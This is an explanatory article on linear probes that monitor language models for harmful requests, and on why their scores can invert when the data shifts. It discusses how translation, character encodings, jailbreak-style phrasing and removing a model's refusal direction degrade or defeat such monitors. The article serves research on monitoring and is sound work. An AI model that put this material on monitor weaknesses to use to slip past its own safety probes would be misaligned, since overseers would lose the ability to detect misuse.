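# When linear harm probes invert their sign under distribution shift

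## How a linear probe reads harm from a model's activations

A linear probe is a small classifier that works on the internal state of a larger neural network. In AI safety, researchers train linear probes to tell harmful text from harmless text while a language model processes it. For example, a probe might be trained to distinguish a request for working malware from a request for help with a spreadsheet. The probe multiplies each number the model has computed for a piece of text by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total counts as evidence of harm. Several AI companies now use linear or slightly more elaborate probes to monitor what people ask of their models and what the models do.

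Like most classifiers, a probe tends to make more mistakes on data unlike its training data. Its scores can also invert, so that harmful items tend to score below harmless ones and its judgements are worse than random guesses. Inversion is easy to miss because the same probe may have done very well in every test on familiar data.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers that is often several thousand long. It then updates every token's vector at each of its layers, typically a few dozen, partly with information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, it converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The vectors at each layer are the model's activations. A prompt produces one vector for each token at each layer, so a 200-token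 prompt in a 40-layer model produces 8,000.

Probe designers must choose which layers and tokens to use, and practice varies. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used the few formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the reply, because the model has processed the whole instruction by then. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used one layer from the middle of the model and, in their simplest probe, averaged the scores of all the tokens. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic joined the vectors from every layer into one long vector, and found that using fewer layers consistently gave worse results. They computed a new score at each token, so the probe can raise an alarm partway through a reply.

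It isn't obvious that a weighted sum of activations should be enough to detect harm. The usual justification is the hypothesis, which Arditi and colleagues describe as widely held, that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. If harm has such a direction, then how far an activation vector extends along it measures how strongly the concept is present. A probe that works well is some evidence for this hypothesis, but it proves only that some direction separates the harmful and harmless examples its developers collected.

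### Fitting the direction

The score of a linear probe is

s = w·h + b

where h is an activation vector, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds them up, which amounts to projecting h onto the direction of w. The constant b moves every score up or down by the same amount and has no effect on their order.

The simplest way to find w is the difference of means, which is the average activation of the harmful training examples minus the average activation of the harmless ones. Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation, with a harmful average of (4, 2) and a harmless average of (1, 1). Then w = (3, 1), the harmful average scores 3×4 + 1×2 = 14, and the harmless average scores 3×1 + 1×1 = 4. Setting b to −9 shifts these scores to 5 and −5, so zero is halfway between them. The gap of 10 is the squared length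 of w, which cannot be negative. A difference-of-means probe therefore never scores the average harmful example below the average harmless one on its own training data, but this is not guaranteed on any other data.

Logistic regression is the more common choice for monitoring. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes logistic regression on one layer's activations as the baseline approach. The method converts the score into a probability of harm, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b in small steps to reduce a penalty over the training examples. The penalty is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A harmful example with p = 0.9 adds about 0.1, while one with p = 0.01 adds about 4.6. The difference of means depends only on two averages,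 but logistic regression responds to individual examples, especially those it currently gets wrong. It can also give a large weight to a small difference if that difference is reliable.

In both methods, the sign of w comes from the training labels, so swapping the labels reverses the sign and changes nothing else about w. The activations themselves don't indicate which end of the axis is harmful. Both methods use the labels only to divide the examples into two groups, so any property that differs between the groups can contribute to w, even if it is unrelated to harm. The sign is fixed after training, whatever text the probe is later applied to.

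### Rankings, thresholds and errors

Suppose a probe gives six requests the following (invented) scores.

| Request | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out an attack on a website's database | harmful | 2.1 |
| Write a phishing email | harmful | 1.4 |
| Write a defamatory article | harmful | 0.3 |
| Explain how a well-known data breach happened | harmless | 0.9 |
| List the health benefits of yoga | harmless | −0.5 |
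| Recommend books on machine learning | harmless | −1.2 |

There are nine ways to pair a harmful request with a harmless one. The harmful request scores higher in eight of them. In the ninth, the defamatory article scores below the question about the data breach. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the proportion of pairs in which the harmful request scores higher, here 8/9 or about 0.89. Equivalently, it is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1, random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. Reversing the sign of w in this example would change the AUROC from 8/9 to 1/9.

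To act on a score, an operator also needs a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. With the threshold at 0, the probe flags all three harmful requests, a recall of 100%, and one of the three harmless ones, a false positive rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 1 removes the false alarm, but the probe then misses the request for the defamatory article.

AUROC does not depend on the threshold. If some change in the input lowered all six scores by 3, a threshold of 0 would catch nothing, yet the AUROC would still be 8/9. An operator who looked only at recall could mistake this for a reversed ranking, although a new threshold would fix it. Looking only at AUROC can also mislead. Most traffic is harmless, so operators can tolerate very few false alarms, and a high AUROC is weak evidence of good performance at such strict thresholds. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent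 Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55% over a baseline whose AUROC was already 0.974. They did this by training the probe to require evidence from several stretches of text.

### The refusal direction

The best-known use of the difference of means in this area is in the study of refusal, chat models' trained tendency to decline harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on a training set of 128 harmful instructions, drawn from four collections of harmful requests, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. For each layer and each token position after the instruction, they subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one, which gave them many candidate vectors per model. They then chose one vector for each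 model by its effects on a separate validation set. Removing the vector should stop refusals of harmful requests, adding it should cause refusals of harmless ones, and the model's behaviour should otherwise change as little as possible.

When the researchers added the chosen vector to the activations at its original layer, the models refused harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, asked for three physical benefits of yoga, replied that the information "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". When the researchers instead removed each activation's component along the vector's direction, at all layers and tokens, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. These interventions show that the direction helps cause refusal, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot establish.

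It is less certain what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues built it from harmful and harmless requests and selected it for its effect on refusals. In a blog post previewing the paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), they cautioned that they had chosen the name for convenience and that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing a person could interpret. Whether a model represents harmfulness and refusal as the same thing matters a good deal for inversion.

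Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, in order to change its behaviour. A steering vector has a sign, as a probe does, and it can also have the opposite of the intended effect on inputs unlike those used to derive it.

### Why developers want probes

Linear probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring a model by having a second language model read every conversation could double the cost of running the model if the second is about as capable as the first. A probe instead reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

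Because a linear probe takes little compute, Anthropic's system uses one to score every exchange with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only exchanges that score above a threshold go to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran it in a shadow deployment on production traffic from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It used about a fortieth of the compute that a single large classifier would have needed. The system depends heavily on the probe's ranking, because the larger classifier never runs on an attack that the probe gives a low score.

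Other developers reported related systems later in 2026. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. This monitoring targets misbehaviour by the models, not harmful requests from users. According to the forum post *Rogue AI Agents*, OpenAI's probes inspect every token the model generates. At Reflection AI, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, replaced the linear probe with a small recurrent network, whose score at each token also depends on earlier tokens. With at most 5% of benign validation conversations flagged, the network caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that monitored the text.

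The Gemini work is the most informative of these about changes in the data. Kramár and colleagues wanted probes that could detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini, and their findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of the model. They left long prompts out of the training data because including them raised the cost of training 22-fold. They then tested the probes on long prompts, which they made by surrounding a request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

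An existing linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. Averaging could cause this by diluting the scores of the harmful tokens. If 50 tokens of a harmful request score 4 each and all other tokens score −1, the average is 0.25 in a 200-token prompt, which is above a threshold of 0, but about −0.9997 in a 900,000-token prompt. Using the highest token scores instead avoids the dilution, but gives stray high scores many more chances to trigger an alarm. One probe of this type missed only 0.4% of the long attacks but wrongly flagged 7.76% of the long harmless prompts. For further work, the researchers selected a design that averages scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest window average. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.23% of the long harmless prompts.

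Dilution alone does not reverse a probe's ranking, even when the miss rate is 99%. In the arithmetic above, the long harmful prompt still scores slightly above a long harmless one made up entirely of tokens at −1. Filler text can weaken the signal and lower the AUROC towards 0.5, but the AUROC falls below 0.5 only if something makes harmful items generally score lower than harmless ones. Developers normally check a probe on held-out data, which are examples set aside from the same source as the training set. A probe can rank these examples almost perfectly and still do worse than chance on data from other sources.

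## What counts as an inverted probe

A probe is inverted if its AUROC is reliably below 0.5 on the target distribution, with its sign fixed beforehand on the training distribution. The training distribution is the kind of data developers fitted the probe on, and the target distribution is the kind they apply it to. The definition depends on how the probe's scores rank examples, not on how many errors it makes.

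### The same errors from opposite rankings

Suppose an operator has set a cut-off of 5, and six items from a new source get the following scores.

| | Harmful items | Harmless items | Recall | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 3, 4, 4.5 | 0, 1, 2 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Case B | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

No item reaches the cut-off in either case, so the probe flags nothing. Case A is a threshold failure, because every harmful item scores above every harmless one and a new cut-off of 2.5 would classify all six correctly. In case B the probe is inverted. A cut-off of 2.5 would flag all three harmless items and none of the harmful ones, and no cut-off would classify more than three of the six correctly.

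*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a clear threshold failure in probes for harmful requests. Tsatsos trained logistic regression probes on four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which many safe requests contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). He then tested them on OR-Bench, which has some prompts that a moderation process judged toxic and others that only sound harmful. A cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, depending on the model, because the toxic prompts scored lower than the unsafe XSTest prompts. The probes still tended to score toxic OR-Bench prompts above the harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84, though less reliably than on XSTest. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness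 to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a similar problem for probes that predict whether a model has answered a medical question correctly. A cut-off tuned on one register, such as textbook prose, did not carry over to another even where the AUROC did.

A probe can also collapse to chance, with an AUROC near 0.5. Its scores then carry no information about harm, but they are not systematically misleading. In a system like Anthropic's, only high-scoring exchanges reach a larger classifier. A probe at chance would forward harmful and harmless exchanges at about the same rate, whereas an inverted probe would tend to forward the harmless ones and hold back the harmful ones.

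Finally, a probe can lose calibration, meaning that the probabilities it produces through logistic regression no longer match how often items are harmful. If a probe is calibrated, then about 90% of the items it gives a probability near 0.9, for example, are harmful. A probe that gave every harmful item 0.99 and every harmless item 0.9 would have an AUROC of 1 but would be badly calibrated, because none of the items at 0.9 would be harmful.

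### Tests on harmful prompts alone

Some alarming published results don't show which of these failures occurred. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Each model had two probes, trained on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful prompts from one of two collections, for 14 probes in all. Every probe was more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from its own training sources, but accuracy fell to between 0% and 30.5% on HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% on AdvBench, two other collections of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the probes' reliance on phrasing and trigger words.

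HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is recall. An accuracy of 0% is therefore not enough to show that a probe has reversed. Recall was 0% in both case A and case B above, and telling them apart requires knowing how harmless prompts score.

The same experiment offers a partial answer, because Wang and colleagues also ran the probes on Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions. One of the probes on Gemma 3 27B wrongly flagged 20.8% of the Dolly prompts and caught 16.5% of the HarmBench prompts. These two rates give one point on the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves. AUROC is the area under this curve. Since the curve never falls as the false positive rate rises, a single point puts limits on the area:

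- The smallest possible area is 0.165 × (1 − 0.208), or about 0.13. This is the case if recall is zero up to a false positive rate of 20.8% and then stays at 16.5% almost to the end.
- The largest possible area is 0.165 × 0.208 + (1 − 0.208), or about 0.83. This is the case if recall is 16.5% from the start and jumps to 100% just after the known point.

The probe could therefore be badly inverted or fairly good. There is some reason to suspect inversion, because nine of the 14 probes flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly. At the cut-offs in use, those nine did worse than flagging prompts at random. Only the full set of scores could show whether their overall ranking of prompts is also worse than random.

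### Measuring ranking, calibration and thresholds separately

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, measured all three properties on the same data. Their detector is related to the linear probe, but its input is the model's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on earlier ones, instead of activations. They inserted three artificial tokens at a fixed place near the start of the prompt and recorded how much attention the last token paid to them. A classifier, called the readout, then used these measurements to produce a harm score. The main readout was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, but they also tried logistic regression and a linear support vector machine.

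The researchers trained the readouts on 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, using Llama 3.1 8B. They tested them on held-out BeaverTails prompts, altered versions of those prompts, and WildJailbreak, which includes prompts phrased to get around a model's refusals. The table gives the results for XGBoost. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of harm and the actual share of harmful prompts. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct), and its best possible value is 1. The last column shows F1 after the researchers chose a new cut-off using some labelled examples of the new data.

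| Test data | AUROC | Calibration error | F1, original cut-off | F1, new cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out BeaverTails | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| English round trip | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Chinese translation | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French translation | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

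Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings. The clearest case is WildJailbreak, where F1 fell by 0.37 and AUROC by 0.14. On the Chinese translation, the two fell almost equally, by 0.19 and 0.18. The comparison is also rough, because F1, unlike AUROC, depends on the proportion of harmful prompts. When the researchers weighted the two classes equally, a threshold from the training distribution gave an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, and the best possible threshold gave 0.796. Much of the apparent threshold failure there therefore came from a change in the proportion of harmful prompts. After the same correction, the F1 gap between the two thresholds was larger for a score based on the refusal direction.

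Strict cut-offs were more fragile. One that flagged about 1% of harmless BeaverTails prompts flagged only 0.2% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts. It caught 3% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, while a well-placed cut-off would have caught 25%.

When Luo and colleagues applied three standard character encodings to both harmful and harmless prompts, the detector's AUROC fell to chance (0.50 to 0.52). When they encoded only the harmful prompts, it was 0.85 to 0.89. A simple character statistic, computed without a language model, scored even higher on that second test, which suggests that the detector was detecting the encoding rather than the harm.

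Among these tests, only machine translation into Japanese produced an inversion. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.228, and the two linear readouts scored between 0.01 and 0.08, an almost perfect reversal. All three readouts had scored about 0.98 on familiar data, so those scores could not have predicted how differently they would perform under shift. Mean AUROC under shift was 0.55 for logistic regression, 0.64 for the linear support vector machine and 0.75 for XGBoost. XGBoost's mean stays above 0.5 despite the inversion on Japanese because it averaged 0.855 over the five shifted conditions in the table.

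Luo and colleagues attribute the Japanese inversion to the translation program, so they do not regard it as clean evidence about the detector. The program had pushed the prompts towards a common register, and the translations resembled one another 2.4 times as closely as the English originals did, measured by shared three-character sequences. This is a good reason not to conclude that Japanese in general reverses harm scores. It is less satisfying as an explanation, since a loss of variety would more naturally weaken a ranking than reverse it, and the similarity figures don't show why the harmful prompts ranked lowest. The result still meets the definition of inversion, provided the translated prompts kept their original meaning. If users had written in the same uniform Japanese, the monitor would have ranked their requests backwards.

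### Apparent inversions

An AUROC can also be below 0.5 when nothing the probe measures has reversed. The direction may never have had a meaningful sign. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, finds the directions along which data varies most, without using labels. As the tutorial *Principal Component Analysis* (2018) points out, if a vector v satisfies the equation that defines such a direction, so does −v, and software may return either one. If harmful items happen to lie at the negative end, the AUROC will be below 0.5 even on the data that produced the direction.

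Researchers who use PCA for steering therefore have to choose the sign in a separate step. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, compares the average projections of the positive and negative examples and reverses the vector if the positive average is lower. *DimSteer* (2026), a method for controlling writing style, uses a language model to compare texts from the two ends of the direction and identify which end shows more of the target property.

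The same ambiguity affects contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method for finding truth directions introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). The method trains a probe on pairs of opposite answers to yes-no questions, and the probe assigns each answer a probability of being true. Training rewards probabilities that add up to 1 and are far from 0.5, but uses no labels for which answer is correct. A probe that gives 0.95 to every true answer and 0.05 to every false one therefore has the same loss as a probe that does the reverse. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) explains that the method learns a contrast and not the classes, so researchers have to use accuracy afterwards to identify which direction means "true". A low AUROC counts as an inversion only once someone has fixed the sign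 on the training distribution.

Labels can cause a similar confusion, because two datasets may use "harmful" for different things. Tsatsos notes that XSTest labels prompts by whether a well-calibrated model should refuse them, while OR-Bench uses the verdict of a moderation process. The probes stayed above chance in that case, but a larger mismatch could push an AUROC below 0.5. Suppose the training labels mark any prompt about violence, while the target labels mark requests that would help someone cause harm. If the target data consists mainly of harmless questions about historical massacres and harmful questions about tax fraud, a probe that detects violence perfectly will score the harmless questions above the harmful ones. This is a real problem for anyone using the probe to detect harmful requests, but neither the model's representation of violence nor the probe's ability to read it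 has changed. Luo and colleagues found a reversal of this general kind when they used their harm score to predict which jailbreaks would succeed.

Small samples are a third source of false inversions. If a probe scores three harmful and three harmless items at random, one of the 20 equally likely orderings of the two classes gives an AUROC of 0. Cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly hold out part of a dataset and train on the rest, can also push results systematically below chance. Suppose a dataset has ten harmful and ten harmless items whose activations carry no information about harm, and a classifier always predicts the more common class in its training data. If the items are held out one at a time, each item's class is the minority among the remaining 19, so the classifier is wrong all 20 times. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, which examined gene-expression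 data, found that this bias lowers both accuracy and AUROC in weak-signal datasets with fewer than about 100 samples.

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, encountered several of these problems with a probe for a different concept. The probe was meant to detect when a model replaces information in a text with information from its memory. Its training data consisted of questions paired with passages, some of which contradicted the model's memory. Yen then applied it to claims the model had extracted from short biographies, including 67 positive examples. The AUROC was 0.22 at one layer and 0.18 at another, both significantly below chance.

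But Yen also scored the same claims with 1,000 random directions, and many got AUROCs just as high or as low. On one closely matched comparison, the middle 95% of random directions had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91. This is probably because such similar claims form tight groups in activation space, so almost any direction separates them one way or the other, though Yen did not test this. Repeating the experiment would not have exposed the problem, because the AUROC at a given layer hardly changed when the model generated the claims again. The low scores are real for those claims, but they are not evidence that anything the probe had learned was reversed.

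The same project produced a false inversion because of how it split its data. Each example had a near-copy with the opposite label. A random split often put one in the training set and the other in the test set, where the probe tended to give it the label of the copy it had trained on. Accuracy at one layer rose from 24.4% to 56% when Yen kept each pair on the same side of the split. An earlier AUROC of 0.397 on another model did not reproduce, and Yen withdrew it too.

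### Why rescaling and flipping do not help

Recalibration, the standard remedy for wrong probabilities, cannot repair an inversion. If an operator replaces each score s with g(s), where g is any strictly increasing function, the items stay in the same order. AUROC depends only on this order, so it doesn't change. In case B, the harmless items would still rank highest.

Luo and colleagues tried Platt scaling, a common method that fits a new probability curve to the scores. They fitted the curve on BeaverTails and applied it unchanged elsewhere. Calibration error fell from 0.366 to 0.146 on WildJailbreak but rose from 0.041 to 0.171 on the English round trip. The Japanese AUROC remained at 0.228. They also fitted a curve to each test set using its own labels, to see how steeply the true probability of harm rose with the score. The slope was close to zero for encoded prompts and −0.81 for Japanese,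 where a higher score meant harm was less likely.

Only a decreasing function, such as a change of sign, would reverse the Japanese ranking and raise the AUROC from 0.228 to 1 − 0.228 = 0.772. Luo and colleagues report 0.772 as the "orientation free" AUROC and note that it is close to the results for Chinese and French. It is a reasonable test of whether the scores still carry information about harm, but it does not measure how the monitor would perform, because an operator would have to know in advance that Japanese prompts needed the opposite sign. Reversing the sign for all traffic would reduce the AUROC on the original data from 0.985 to 0.015.

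Researchers can't tell from the training data when to flip a probe's sign. *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* makes this point about forecasts that did worse than chance. Flipping them would have helped only if the researchers could have decided to do so from the training data, where accuracy was well above 0.5.

Choosing the better orientation after seeing the labels also makes useless probes look better than chance. For three harmful and three harmless items with random scores, the AUROC averages 0.5, but the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC averages 0.71. This effect shrinks in larger samples but never completely disappears.

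Researchers sometimes build this choice into how they report results. Burns and colleagues calculated accuracy under both possible labellings of each test set and kept the higher value. This is understandable because their method leaves the sign open, but they also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others. Under this convention, a probe that was right 30% of the time on a new dataset would be reported as right 70% of the time. These results therefore cannot show whether the same end of the direction corresponded to truth on every dataset.

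Charts can hide reversals too. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) tests probes that predict how reliable a model's answers are, using a measure on which 1 is ideal, 0 is chance and negative values are worse than chance. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one attention-based probe averaged 0.63 on familiar data and −0.36 after training on a single dataset from a different task. The full results table includes the negative values, but the paper's opening chart plots them as 0, so a probe that is worse than chance looks merely uninformative.

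## The geometry of a sign flip

Whether a probe inverts depends on its weight vector w, which is fixed by training, and on Δ′, the average harmful activation minus the average harmless activation on the target data. (Δ is the same difference on the training data.) If w·Δ′ is negative, the average harmful item scores below the average harmless one. When the scores in each class are roughly bell-shaped, this is also the condition for an AUROC below 0.5.

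### The condition for inversion

If the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the probe's scores in each class do too, because a score is a weighted sum of activations. When the score of a randomly drawn harmless item is subtracted from that of a randomly drawn harmful item, the constant b cancels. The difference has mean w·Δ′ and variance w·(Σ0 + Σ1)w, which is the sum of the two classes' score variances. Here Σ0 and Σ1 are the covariance matrices of the harmless and harmful activations, which list how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together.

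AUROC is the probability that the subtraction gives a positive number:

AUROC = Φ( w·Δ′ / √(w·(Σ0 + Σ1)w) )

Φ(x) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below x. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16. The denominator is always positive, so the sign of w·Δ′ alone determines which side of 0.5 the AUROC falls on. Noisier target data move the AUROC towards 0.5 but never past it.

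The condition can fail when scores are far from Gaussian. Suppose three harmful items score 1, a fourth scores −10, and all harmless items score 0. The harmful average is −1.75, below the harmless average, yet the AUROC is 0.75 because three of the four harmful items outrank every harmless one.

### An example with content and style

In a hypothetical model, each activation has two features. One responds to content, or how harmful a request is, and the other to style, such as how blunt the wording is. Within each class, the features vary independently, each with a variance of 1. In the training data, harmful requests are on average 1 higher on content and 3 higher on style than harmless ones, perhaps because they came from a collection of curt commands.

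The difference of means gives w = (1, 3). The denominator is √(2 × (1² + 3²)), or about 4.47. On data like the training data, w·Δ′ is 1×1 + 3×3 = 10, so the AUROC is Φ(2.24), or 0.987. The table shows what happens when only the style difference changes.

| Target data | Δ′ | w·Δ′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | (1, 3) | 10 | 0.987 |
| Classes no longer differ in style | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.59 |
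| Harmful requests slightly less blunt | (1, −1) | −2 | 0.33 |
| Harmful requests much less blunt | (1, −3) | −8 | 0.04 |

The ranking flips when the style difference passes −1/3, where the style term cancels the content term. A probe that used only content, with w = (1, 0), would have an AUROC of 0.76 in every row.

Losing a spurious correlate therefore leaves this probe a little above chance. The probe inverts only if the correlate reverses, so that harmful requests in the target data are less blunt than harmless ones. Researchers can explain an AUROC of 0.59 by showing that the probe relied on style, but to explain 0.33 they also need to show that the style difference runs the other way in the target data.

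The model's representation of content could also reverse. With no style difference, Δ′ = (−1, 0) and the AUROC is 0.41. But if the original style difference remains, Δ′ = (−1, 3) and the AUROC is 0.96. The probe appears to work well even though a content-only probe would score 0.24.

A stronger correlate makes the probe more accurate on familiar data and easier to invert. If the training difference in style had been 1 instead of 3, w would be (1, 1). The AUROC on familiar data would be only 0.84, but the ranking would flip only if the style difference fell below −1.

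A difference-of-means probe can flip sign only if at least one feature differs in opposite directions in the two datasets. Since w equals Δ, w·Δ′ adds up each feature's training difference times its target difference, and the sum can be negative only if at least one of those products is negative. Other fitting methods don't guarantee that a feature has reversed when the probe flips.

### Comparing the directions of two probes

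The angle between a probe's weight vector and that of a second probe trained on the target data is a poor guide to how well the first probe will transfer. The cosine of this angle is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

In two studies of harm probes, the harm direction rotated between versions of a model, but none of the transferred probes inverted. Tsatsos applied probes trained on base models to two later versions of each model, one distilled from a reasoning model and one tuned for chat. The safety direction had rotated by up to 35°, but the probes kept a similar AUROC. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found a larger rotation in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, where the harm directions of the base and chat versions were 73° apart. The base direction still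 had an AUROC of 0.922 on the chat version, compared with 0.979 for the chat version's own direction. Recall at a 1% false positive rate fell much more, from 0.751 to 0.175.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose a better measure, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For probes with weight vectors wA and wB, it is

cosΣ(wA, wB) = wA·ΣwB / ( √(wA·ΣwA) × √(wB·ΣwB) )

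where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the test data, with both classes together. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The whole expression is therefore the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores. It is negative if items that score high on one probe tend to score low on the other.

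The weighting matters because activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Suppose two independent features have variances of 1 and 0.0001. The probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) point in nearly opposite directions, with an ordinary cosine of −0.98, but their Mahalanobis cosine is +0.98. The weights of 10 and −10 apply to a feature that barely changes from item to item, so the two probes rank items almost identically. Real activations are similarly uneven. Those that Ying and colleagues studied had 8,192 dimensions, but the variance was concentrated in fewer than 100.

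Ying and colleagues trained logistic regression probes for truth and lying on Llama 3.3 70B and tested each on the other datasets. They then fitted a straight line to predict AUROC from each similarity measure. The Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), and the ordinary cosine accounted for 56% (R² = 0.56). Ordinary cosines were near zero for most pairs of datasets, including one pair with an AUROC of 0.99 and another with 0.60. One probe inverted, with an AUROC of about 0.28 on data from other sources.

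The relationship does not seem to depend on the data being Gaussian. In simulations with five kinds of distribution, some skewed or with many extreme values, R² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and at most 0.553 for the ordinary cosine.

Ying and colleagues left the theory to future work, and *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) derives it from textbook results, including the AUROC formula above. If wB is the best linear probe for target data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, then ΣwB points along Δ′. The numerator wA·ΣwB is therefore a positive multiple of wA·Δ′, so the Mahalanobis cosine is negative exactly when probe A inverts. If wB has an AUROC of 0.99, a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75 for probe A, and a cosine of −0.5 to about 0.25.

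This derivation also makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising, because both quantities depend on w·Δ′. The measure is useful for explaining a failure but not much use as an early warning, because fitting wB requires labelled target data, and anyone with those labels can calculate the probe's AUROC directly.

### Class means and fitted directions

Developers can't control Δ′, but they can choose how to compute w. If the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best direction on the training data is Fisher's linear discriminant, w = Σ⁻¹Δ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on noisy features and uses correlations between features to cancel noise. The difference of means is the special case in which the features are equally noisy and vary independently. Logistic regression also accounts for noise.

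Noise cancellation helps a probe separate the classes but can create a new way for it to invert. Suppose that within each class, a harm feature and a jargon feature each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. In training, harmful requests average 1 higher than harmless ones on the harm feature and the same on jargon, so the class-mean direction is (1, 0), with an AUROC of 0.76. Fisher's direction is (1, −0.8). It subtracts jargon to remove the noise that the two features share, which raises the AUROC to 0.88.

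Now suppose that harmful requests in the target data score 2 higher on jargon than harmless ones, while the harm difference stays at 1 and the correlation is unchanged. The class-mean probe stays at 0.76, and the fitted probe falls to 0.24. No difference between the classes has reversed, but the fitted probe inverted because it had a negative weight on jargon, which distinguishes the classes only in the target data.

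Comparisons of the two approaches on real models give mixed results. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compared harm probes on seven safety benchmarks and nine chat models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. They took the activations of each prompt's last token at every layer. One method scored each layer by projecting its activation onto the class-mean direction, and the other used a logistic regression boundary. Both methods then combined the scores from all layers with another logistic regression.

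On new prompts from familiar benchmarks, the fitted boundaries had an average AUROC of 0.954, against 0.911 for class means. Sim and Park then trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, rotating through all seven. Both methods averaged 0.889 in this test, so class means lost less under the shift. Class means did better on ToxicChat (0.877 against 0.799) and JailbreakBench (0.937 against 0.871), and fitted boundaries did better on DoNotAnswer (0.933 against 0.868) and WildJailbreak (0.965 against 0.920).

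Class means did slightly better in a related comparison on three benchmarks that Sim and Park had designated as hard in advance. When these benchmarks were held out, a probe that used only each activation's distances to the two class averages had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.825 for one that used only fitted boundaries. On familiar benchmarks, the distance probe had scored 0.883 and the boundary probe 0.950.

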